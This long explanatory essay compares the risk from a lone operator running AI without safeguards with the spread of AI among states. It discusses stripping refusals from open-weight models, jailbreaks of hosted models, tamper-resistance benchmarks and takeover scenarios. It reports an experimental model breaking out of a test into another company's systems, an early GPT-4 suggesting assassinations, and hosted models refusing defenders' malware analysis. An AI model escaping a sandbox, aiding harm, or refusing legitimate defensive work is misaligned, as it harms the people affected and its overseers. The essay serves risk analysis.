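# The risk from a single operator who runs AI without safeguards, compared with the spread of AI among states

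## What are AI safeguards, and who is able to run a model without them?

AI safeguards are measures against the harmful use of AI systems. Developers choose what a system learns, train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen what people ask of it, watch for patterns of abuse and close the accounts of people who misuse it. These measures protect the public only while the operator, the person or group that runs the system and decides what to use it for, keeps them on. An operator who runs AI without safeguards may be a criminal, a hobbyist or a company in a hurry, and may be one person working alone. A separate danger is the spread of advanced AI to more governments. Comparing the two dangers requires knowing where the safeguards are and who can bypass them.

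### Models, weights and access

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Its weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model, determine what it does. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has about 753 billion weights, according to Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Requirements*. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey to which more than 100 experts contributed. But a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has a copy can run and alter it.

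Developers decide how much access to give outsiders. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels, from no outside access to public release of the weights, training data and code. The most important distinction for safety is between hosted and open-weight models. People can use a hosted model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, only through its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor, limit or cut off their use. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Z.ai's GLM-5.3. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most of their developers don't release the training data and code.

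Nobody can recall an open-weight model. A website can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but copies remain on other sites and private disks. The developer also can't make anyone install a corrected version. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai presented the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security holes. The company published the weights on 28 August and could not withdraw them after that.

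There are still good reasons to publish weights. Most of the world's researchers and small firms could never afford to train such a model. With the weights, they can study it, adapt it to a minority language or a medical task, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the risk for models too weak to be dangerous. But open-weight models follow closely behind the frontier, the most capable models at a given date. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the lag between a capability first appearing in any model and appearing in an open-weight one was already under a year.

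### The layers of safeguards, and where each one sits

The earliest safeguard is the choice of training data. Leaving out certain virology papers, for example, produces a model with less knowledge of dangerous biology. But sorting text on the scale of the web is expensive and error-prone, and whether a text is harmful often depends on who reads it. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026), an explainer for people in policy, adds that a model can still use a dangerous fact missing from its training data if someone supplies it with the request, for instance through a search tool.

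Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. After the main training, people rate the model's answers, and the developer uses those ratings to train it further, so that it learns to decline these requests. Kim describes the result as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that stays in the weights. Like data selection, trained refusals are part of the model itself, but an operator who removes them can get at the knowledge underneath, whereas a model trained on filtered data lacks that knowledge.

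The other safeguards sit outside the model. Filters, which developers call classifiers, are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), two of the company's June 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share the same underlying model, and the difference between them is their safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. It set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through, and a blocked request goes to an older model instead.

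Monitoring works after the fact. The developer keeps records and searches them for patterns, because a harmful project can consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. The final layer is access control. The developer closes the accounts of abusers or, as with Mythos 5, admits only customers it has chosen. Banned users can return under false names. But the security researcher Joshua Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an attacker who works through a hosted model leaves a log of methods, aims and targets, which investigators can read later.

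A downloaded model retains its trained refusals and the effects of training-data filtering, but not the filters, monitoring and account bans that the developer applies on its own servers. Some developers ship filters alongside the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates such additions as "trivially disabled" and useful mainly against accidents and unsophisticated users. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had equipped GLM-5.3 with request filters, monitoring and trained refusals, and that critics replied that such measures become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Z.ai's precautions therefore became much less effective on the day of release. After that, their value depends on tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model whose weights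 one holds.

Agents add one more layer of safeguards, which the operator controls. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs or opening files. The harm it can do depends heavily on its permissions and on whether it works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, makes this point in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. Whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to use a sandbox, even if the developer recommends one.

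### Four routes to a system without safeguards

An operator can train a model and never add safeguards. Training a frontier model takes the hundreds of millions of dollars already mentioned, a large staff of specialists, and data centres full of chips. Governments and big companies can do it. One person can train a small model on a private budget, but it gives them little that better models do not already offer.

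A stripped model is a copy of an open-weight model whose trained refusals someone has removed. People share and sell such copies as "uncensored" or "abliterated". The blogger Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the price of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. Many operators don't need to pay that, because others have already posted stripped copies online. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels on the site in July 2026. Some models hardly need stripping, because their safeguards are easy to bypass. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that researchers at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts with simple techniques.

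The main expense of this route is hardware, which a private person can afford. Spheron, which rents out computing power, lists machines that can run the full GLM-5.3 for about $82 an hour, or a compressed version for about $11. At the lower price, a week of uninterrupted use comes to roughly $1,900. An operator who doesn't want to involve a rental company can buy a machine instead. Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion weights, runs in compressed form on a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, according to Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*. By Unsloth's measure, that version keeps about 82% of the original's accuracy. In September 2026 Apple was selling desktops with up to 512 gigabytes, according to Popular AI's *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* (2026), and Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for the full-sized GLM-5.3. This route takes the skill of a competent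 hobbyist, and less for someone who downloads a ready-made copy.

The third route is to jailbreak a hosted model, which means wording a request so that it gets past the safeguards. This needs no hardware and costs little more than an ordinary account, but it takes skill and patience, and now a great deal of both against the best-defended models. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Narrower jailbreaks do turn up, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to them. Researchers at Amazon found one within days of the launch. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write an exploit, which is a working way to break into a system through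 a flaw. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. A set of US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, stops the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms. A jailbreak of a hosted model gives only a temporary advantage, because the developer can block it, whereas a model stripped of its safeguards stays that way.

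The remaining way to get a frontier model without safeguards is to steal its weights. The thief would have the model without the safeguards that run outside it, and could then remove its refusals as well. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case as of December 2025. They doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers, who in practice are likely to be states. A person acting alone would most likely get access by working at the company, and some developers say they guard against insiders too. The thief would also need hardware powerful enough to run the model.

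A person without government backing or great wealth has two practical options, and only a model with its safeguards removed gives them lasting control and privacy.

### How much a missing safeguard adds

An operator without safeguards is dangerous only to the extent that the model provides uplift, meaning that it lets a person achieve more than they could by other available means. In the Amazon case, the safeguard failed, but an attacker would have gained almost nothing, because every other model Anthropic tried on the same task, including a small and much weaker one, produced the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but the argument about uplift doesn't depend on it.

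Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It would have been serious for a model to lead an attacker to the flaw at that time, before any other tool could find it, but doing so today adds nothing because every security scanner detects it.

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Using this measure avoids counting against a new model what people could already do with a search engine. But Bengio and colleagues point out that each release may add only a little risk to the one before, and a long series of small, acceptable increases can still add up to a large one.

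### Who runs a model without safeguards, and why

A malicious operator wants to do harm or profit from it, and removes safeguards because they hinder this. Most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to remove them, so the concern is with a small number of motivated people.

A careless operator can cause harm without intending to. Hall recounts that in the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not intend to attack another company. If a leading laboratory can make this kind of mistake, so can a hobbyist who gives an agent unrestricted access to a computer.

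Other operators object to safeguards on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the training behind them is "censorship" and that removing it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". The complaint has some merit. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's model, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so its staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. But what these objectors release also reaches operators with other motives. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model of its safeguards themselves, but that distributing finished copies on a mass scale goes further.

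States are also operators, on a much larger scale. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, and state proliferation is its spread to more governments, as with nuclear weapons. For AI, this means more governments build, buy or steal systems that give them dangerous military, intelligence or cyber capabilities.

The standard response to a hostile state is deterrence, which means preventing an act by credibly threatening retaliation. Deterrence depends on the actor intending the act and being identifiable afterwards. A careless operator doesn't intend the harm, and a malicious one who runs a model without safeguards on a private machine may well never be identified.

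### Misuse and alignment

A safeguard against misuse keeps people from getting harmful help from an AI system. Alignment is about whether the system itself pursues what its makers intend. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

Protections against misuse and against a model pursuing aims of its own can fail separately. A model stripped of its safeguards may have no hidden aims and carry out a criminal's instructions, in which case the harm comes entirely from the person giving the orders. A hosted model with excellent filters might still pursue something nobody asked for when it works as an agent. In practice the two protections overlap, because developers use much the same training on human ratings to make a model both helpful and less likely to do harm. Someone who retrains a model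 to remove its refusals may therefore change more of its behaviour than they intended, and no developer is monitoring a private machine for such changes.

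## If safe AI can be built, why does one person who skips the safety still matter?

Even if alignment research succeeds and one laboratory builds a very capable AI that harms nobody, somebody else can still build another with less care, or download a model and remove its safeguards. The blogger Dynomight explains in *The second system problem* why so much of the danger would remain.

### The second system

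The argument has four steps:

1. An AI far more capable than people is dangerous by default, meaning that it will do great harm unless someone takes particular care to prevent it.
2. With enough care, someone can find a safe design.
3. The existence of a safe design does not make the next builder use it.
4. So finding a safe design does not, by itself, make the world safe.

Dynomight imagines two builders. One is careful, solves the very hard problem of safety and switches on a harmless AI. The other admires the result and wants one too, meaning no harm, but is "dumb and sloppy" about the safety, and everyone dies. If the argument holds, somebody has to make sure that nobody builds an unsafe AI anywhere, for as long as people are able to build one. Governments could regulate AI development, keep research secret, restrict hardware or watch everybody. Dynomight argues that these measures have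 little to do with the technical problem of alignment and may be harder to achieve than solving it.

This argument can be extended to rank regulation above alignment. If governments can keep powerful AI away from everyone who would run it unsafely, they could also keep it away from the leading laboratories, and the danger would be gone whether or not anyone had solved alignment. If governments can't do this, an aligned system in one laboratory leaves everyone else's systems as dangerous as they were. On this view, survival depends on regulation in either case, and alignment is worth having only for its benefits to medicine or the economy.

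That conclusion goes too far. The leading laboratories will probably build the most capable systems first, and alignment directly affects whether those systems are safe. A ban that leaves people a safe version is also easier to maintain than a ban on everything. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that an aligned AI can't help stop an unsafe one, which is the main point in dispute.

The third step is firmer, though self-interest will make many builders adopt a safe design. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that an aligned system is more useful to its developer. But it also describes a "dangerous valley". Developers don't release a very unsafe system, because it threatens them too. A somewhat safer one may be worth releasing for the developer, who collects the profit while other people bear most of the remaining risk, even if the release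 does society more harm than good.

*ASI existential risk* (Michael Nielsen, 2025) argues that an unrestricted system is easier to build than an aligned one. Its builder has the clear goal of understanding reality as deeply as possible. The builder of an aligned system has to add limits, and people disagree about where those belong. Armies, open-source groups and people who value truth above all may each set them differently. Someone who starts with a downloaded model hardly has to build anything to get an unrestricted system, since removing the refusals of a leading open-weight model costs about $1,200.

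### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

The argument about AI is a special case of an older worry about technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

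Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would have made physicists wonder about the reason, and some would have guessed right. Governments could have confiscated some glass and batteries, but not all of them, and extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what happens would have destroyed many cities.

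Real nuclear bombs may be simpler to design than they look. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee of a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. The scarce ingredient is the nuclear material.

According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom defines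 devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
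| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Very many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up |
| 0 | A physics experiment that turns the planet into exotic matter | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people set off the disaster by accident |

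A malicious operator of AI belongs to Type 1, and rival states mostly to Type 2a. Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage one use does. Bostrom imagines a world where five people of modest skill could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same group could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. A hobbyist can already run a model stripped of its safeguards, so whether AI creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends mainly on how much damage the model lets its operator do.

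Dynomight's sloppy builder doesn't fit neatly into the table. This person doesn't want to destroy anything, so they aren't part of Type 1's apocalyptic residual. They don't fit Type 0 either, because it requires a hidden danger and this one isn't hidden. Far more people are careless than want to end the world, so if an unsafe AI can do catastrophic damage without anyone wanting it to, counting only people with apocalyptic motives understates the risk.

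Bostrom's remedies are far-reaching policing and global governance. For AI, Dynomight sees three ways a safe first system could protect the world from an unsafe second one. It could stop anyone from building the second, stay so far ahead that the second never matters, or be as effective as any unsafe system.

### A protective AI

A guardian AI would have to be safe and also defeat dangerous AIs built later. Dynomight observes that the usual ways of making an AI safe make it a poor guard. A more capable system will outwit a guardian with deliberately limited abilities. A guardian that only follows orders will lose to an agent that pursues goals on its own, and one that only answers questions can't act. A guardian sealed off from the world can't stop another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes. An effective guardian needs wide powers, perhaps including control of weapons, and its makers have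 to be right about its safety the first time they hand those powers over.

In AI safety, a "pivotal act" is a step that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The usual example is a swarm of tiny machines that melts the world's AI chips. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, doubts that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, will perform one. He expects AI to progress gradually enough that the first AGI would have to rely on ordinary means, such as hacking rival projects and then watching for new ones. That could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try it. In Herd's scenario, AGI would then spread until someone tells theirs to hide, improve itself and take over.

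One reader of Herd's essay found a contradiction in it. If whoever attacks first wins, then the first AGI could have won too, so a pivotal act was feasible after all. If the first AGI is too weak for that, a later attacker should be too weak as well. A reply in the same discussion was that a feasible act may still be so bloody that decent people put it off and the worst people go first. Besides, the contradiction arises only if the attacker wants to rule. Someone who wants to destroy, or who destroys by accident, doesn't need to suppress rivals afterwards, so an AI that could never have protected anyone may still be able to cause devastation.

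Even a capable defensive AI would work under legal restrictions that a hostile AI ignores. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the legal forms that a defensive AI could take. A private security company may defend its clients' systems but has few rights to act outside them. A police force can act only after somebody has broken a law, and only on its own territory. An army can act abroad, but it risks starting a war. A hostile AI can break into servers and hire people with stolen money. The defender also has advantages, including lawful funds, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments could loosen the rules for defensive AI, but then everyone would live with an AI that has those extra powers.

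### A lead that nobody can close

The second hope is that the first safe AI will improve so quickly that no later system catches up. This relies on Bostrom's earlier idea that a system sufficiently more intelligent than its rivals gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), an attempt to refute Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, identifies this as his first proposition and criticizes his failure to define intelligence in a measurable way. Without a measure, nobody can say how large a lead would be enough.

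If no AI can pull far ahead of all the others, a guardian AI can't secure the world, just as a rogue AI can't conquer it alone. Open-weight models have so far trailed the most advanced models by less than a year, which gives little reason to expect a lasting lead.

A lead may be the wrong kind of protection. Relative strength matters in a contest for markets or territory, but the danger of a weapon is what it does to the people it hits. A germ that an older AI helped design is no less deadly because a better AI exists somewhere else. Unless the leader uses its time to stop others or build defences, the second system still eventually reaches the dangerous level.

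### Safe systems that compete on equal terms

The remaining hope is that safe AI can be as effective as unsafe AI. Nobody would then need to rule the world or stay ahead forever, because the many people with safe AI could compete successfully with the few whose AI is unsafe. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) develops this idea most fully. Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings.

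The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano applies this idea to AI by assuming that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means things like money, computing power and allies, which people can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

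Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AI control the other 99%. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI. If each group can copy whatever the unaligned AI does, each should do as well as it does, and humans should end up with about 99% of the influence. Under these assumptions, one operator who skips the safety hardly matters, because an AI that starts with a small share of resources should end up with a similarly small share of influence.

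Christiano offers this as a working assumption to be tested. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, replied that an AI that defers to its user will also inherit the user's mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy and so being unable to copy it. Christiano answered that the AI he has in mind wouldn't wait for detailed orders. Its user would want it to gather useful resources and leave the user in control, and it would know as much as an unaligned AI about which resources are worth having. The two did not settle the matter. But safeguards have already handicapped a defender at least once, when American models refused to help Hugging Face with part of its investigation of a break-in.

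Christiano himself named another failure, similar to that of the careless operator. Even if researchers understand alignment, many people may not bother with it and may entrust their resources to an unaligned AI because it looks attractive at first. Unaligned AI would then control a growing share of resources without having to compete for it.

The assumption is weakest where attack is easier than defence, because copying an attack doesn't undo its damage the way copying a rival's investments offsets the rival's gains. As a rough calculation, suppose it takes *k* dollars of defence to cancel one dollar of attack, and the attacker holds a share *s* of all resources. If the defenders spend everything they have, they hold out as long as 1 − *s* is at least *k* × *s*, which means *s* is at most 1/(1 + *k*). The attacker therefore needs more than half of all resources if attack and defence cost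 the same, but only more than 1% if defence costs 99 times as much. A small group with a millionth of the world's resources could overcome the defence only if attack were about a million times cheaper, or ten thousand times cheaper if the defenders spent just 1% of what they have.

Those ratios are large, and in most fields nothing suggests that they are real. One of Herd's readers thought biotechnology came closest and doubted that other fields favoured the attacker nearly as much. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also rates biology as strongly favouring attack today, though it calls its ratings speculative. It also proposes a "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in one field, and that is enough for a takeover, good defences in all the other fields don't help. An average across fields can therefore mislead, though "theorem" is too strong a word for this point.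 If biology alone had a ratio that large, the lone operator would matter again.

Even where the assumption holds, a great many people could die in the struggle. The assumption is only about who has influence over the long-run future, and the side with safe AI could keep nearly all of that influence despite the deaths.

### Doubts that any one system could be so destructive

Many critics accept the argument about the second system but deny its first step. That step usually rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable AI with the wrong goal has a reason to seek them at humanity's expense. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends the thesis against two objections from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that an action is useful only relative to the alternatives, and that extreme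 power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power. The paper replies that a vastly superior AI would lose little by taking over, and that for some goals, such as maximising pleasure, more power always helps.

The other objection is that an AI may have only a set of habits learned in training, each triggered by particular situations, rather than a single goal that it pursues to the end. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that any AI that counts as general will be able to plan, and that an AI that can plan will recognize that power is useful. They call the case credible but not established, which seems right because nobody has yet been able to study such machines.

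Other critics think the danger lies in people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs their view as "the Argument from Human Frailty". On this view, present and near-future AI poses serious risks to society only in combination with human failings such as ignorance, recklessness and malice, so society should guard against those failings. This is a reason to worry less about machines with aims of their own, but not about the lone operator, who is an example of these failings. Nielsen thinks the underlying problem is the power that very capable AI confers, whether people or machines wield it. The argument about the second system therefore still works if its first step is only that such an AI enables whoever runs it to do great harm.

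In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questions that version too. People often say that technology is making small groups more destructive through guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, but Hanson has yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He also warns against building policy around unlikely extremes, citing the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". His demand for data is fair, and anyone who claims the trend already exists should meet it. It has less force against a new capability. Hanson wrote years before anyone could download a model that finds security holes, and past trends are a poor guide to sudden jumps. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

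Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society has other protections. It can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic material and use the police and intelligence services, with AI to help. People who take this view can accept that a safe design does not make the world safe by itself, because they never expected it to. Nielsen accepts that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions and will work for AI in the short term, but he thinks institutions may not adapt as fast as AI improves.

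### A faithful AI with a bad owner

A perfectly aligned AI can be just as dangerous in the wrong hands as one built without safeguards. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI acts. If the principal wants to do harm, better alignment makes the harm easier. It also protects the principal from a catastrophic accident, a risk that might otherwise make them hesitate to use the system.

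Guest and colleagues contrast minimal definitions of "aligned", under which an AI tries to do what a particular person or organisation wants, with maximal ones, under which it does what is morally good. Most technical work aims at something close to the minimal kind. *Position* (2026) points out that the methods do not guarantee good ends, and that a malicious actor could use them to build a machine for censorship.

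An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows what a model can do when it is trained only to be helpful. OpenAI first trained the model on human ratings to be as helpful as possible, and only later to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues report that a tester posed as a radical opposed to AI between those two stages, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI never intended to release that version.

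Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a dilemma in aligning AGI. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, but an aligned one might help some humans take power from everyone else. A would-be dictator has little use for an AI that nobody can control, so progress on alignment can make a human takeover more likely. They think AI can in principle be aligned without this side effect, but that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

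A hosted model is aligned with its developer, and better alignment makes it refuse more of a user's harmful requests. Someone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to serve them instead. An AI that followed good values of its own would be better protection, since it would refuse a bad owner's harmful requests. But as another of Herd's readers objected, the owner of an open-weight model can currently remove those values easily and keep nearly all of the model's abilities.

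## How well do safeguards hold once a model can be downloaded?

An operator who has a model's weights can switch off its external filters for free and remove its trained refusals at a price a hobbyist can afford. The safeguard that has held up best is keeping the model from learning a dangerous subject in the first place. To get around this, someone has to teach the model that subject, which takes training material and effort, though researchers disagree about how much.

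### Why holding the weights is enough

Downloading a model doesn't include the filters that run on the developer's servers. If the developer releases other filters alongside the weights, an operator can run the model without them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) still think such filters can be well worth releasing.

A downloaded model comes with its trained refusals, but the developer created them by adjusting the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Removing the refusals is inexpensive because the model already has the underlying knowledge and the operator doesn't have to teach it anything. For the same reason, the altered model can remain about as capable as the original.

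Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, tamper resistance can only make safeguards harder to remove, and a safeguard works if removing it takes more resources than the people it is meant to stop have.

### Tests on 21 models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. The team came mainly from the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. Some kinds of tampering were deliberate attacks, and others imitated how a business adapts a model to its own needs. For each combination of model and tampering, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. The team scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model helped.

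They also counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search would have favored attacks that damage the model so badly that it agrees to everything but gets most of it wrong, which makes it little use to a criminal. When the team pushed for harmfulness alone, one model with 8 billion weights fell from 59% to 18% on the general test.

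Under this condition, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Five of them were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened against misuse or tampering. Most of the five did hardly better than the ordinary version. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored about 0.18 on the general test before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version, so few people would choose to use it.

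The team also applied published defences themselves and tuned two of them as well as they could. Against a deliberately weak attack, one defence cut a model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82. This helps explain why published claims about tamper resistance conflict. A defence's inventors often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Outsiders who then attack the same kinds of defences usually defeat them within a few hundred steps.

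The 21 models in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* were small for models described as leading. None had more than 8 billion weights, while GLM-5.3 has over ninety times as many. Several were base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse, so they had few refusals to remove. The results are good evidence about hardening methods but weaker evidence about frontier models. Hossain and colleagues also ran smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, and found them about as easy to tamper with as their smaller relatives. Under the same attack, the 70-billion model scored 0.93 and its 8-billion relative scored 0.83. Anthropic's researchers removed the restrictions from GLM-5.3, which is at the top of the open-weight range, and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

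### The safety gap

A harm score doesn't show how much a model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied them:

*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance*

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a multiple-choice test about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them, but the knowledge they test overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the model's result with its safeguards removed minus its result with them intact.

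Take the biology results for the smallest Llama model in the study, which has 1 billion weights. Its accuracy was 0.57. With its safeguards intact it complied with 2% of dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability was 0.57 × 0.02, or about 0.01. After the researchers stripped it, it complied with 58%, which gives 0.57 × 0.58, or 0.33. The gap is 0.32. The same calculation for larger Llama models gives:

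| Weights (billions) | Accuracy | Compliance, intact | Compliance, stripped | Capability, intact | Capability, stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the safeguards did not change the models' accuracy, which fits the view that refusal training barely affects what a model knows. Dombrowski and colleagues report that altered models answer more dangerous requests than the originals, and that this gap generally widens with model size. It narrows at 70 billion parameters because the original model already answered 18% of dangerous requests.

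The gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model stripped of them measures how much the safeguards were doing, not how dangerous the model is. A model released without safeguards has a gap of zero. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen models in the study complied with 74% of dangerous biology requests as released, and stripping it made it less compliant. A better measure of a model's usefulness to a malicious operator is its capability once stripped, which doubles from the smallest Llama to the largest. With their safeguards on, those two models look almost equally harmless. Yet as of mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models without safeguards.

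The formula is rough. A model that guesses at random on a four-choice test scores 25%, so the formula would attribute some dangerous capability even to a completely ignorant and completely obedient model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology questions, which makes the small Llama's 57% much less impressive. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that a model may know less about dangerous questions than about the harmless ones that stand in for them, in which case the formula overstates its dangerous capability. These problems change little for the larger models, since 85% is far above what such tricks achieve.

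Removing safeguards can reduce a model's quality. One technique made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse in most cases, with smaller losses in larger models. Another left quality almost unchanged. Model size was a bigger obstacle. The researchers' standard tools couldn't handle the 405-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight high-end chips, so they wrote a separate procedure that could.

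Dombrowski and colleagues also retrained the largest Llama model on harmless answers only, and its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 3% to 77%. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could accidentally remove the model's refusals, and might not know unless it checks.

### What intact models already give away

Removing a model's refusals matters less if it rarely refuses anyway. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, examined this in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open-weight models and four hosted ones. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list.

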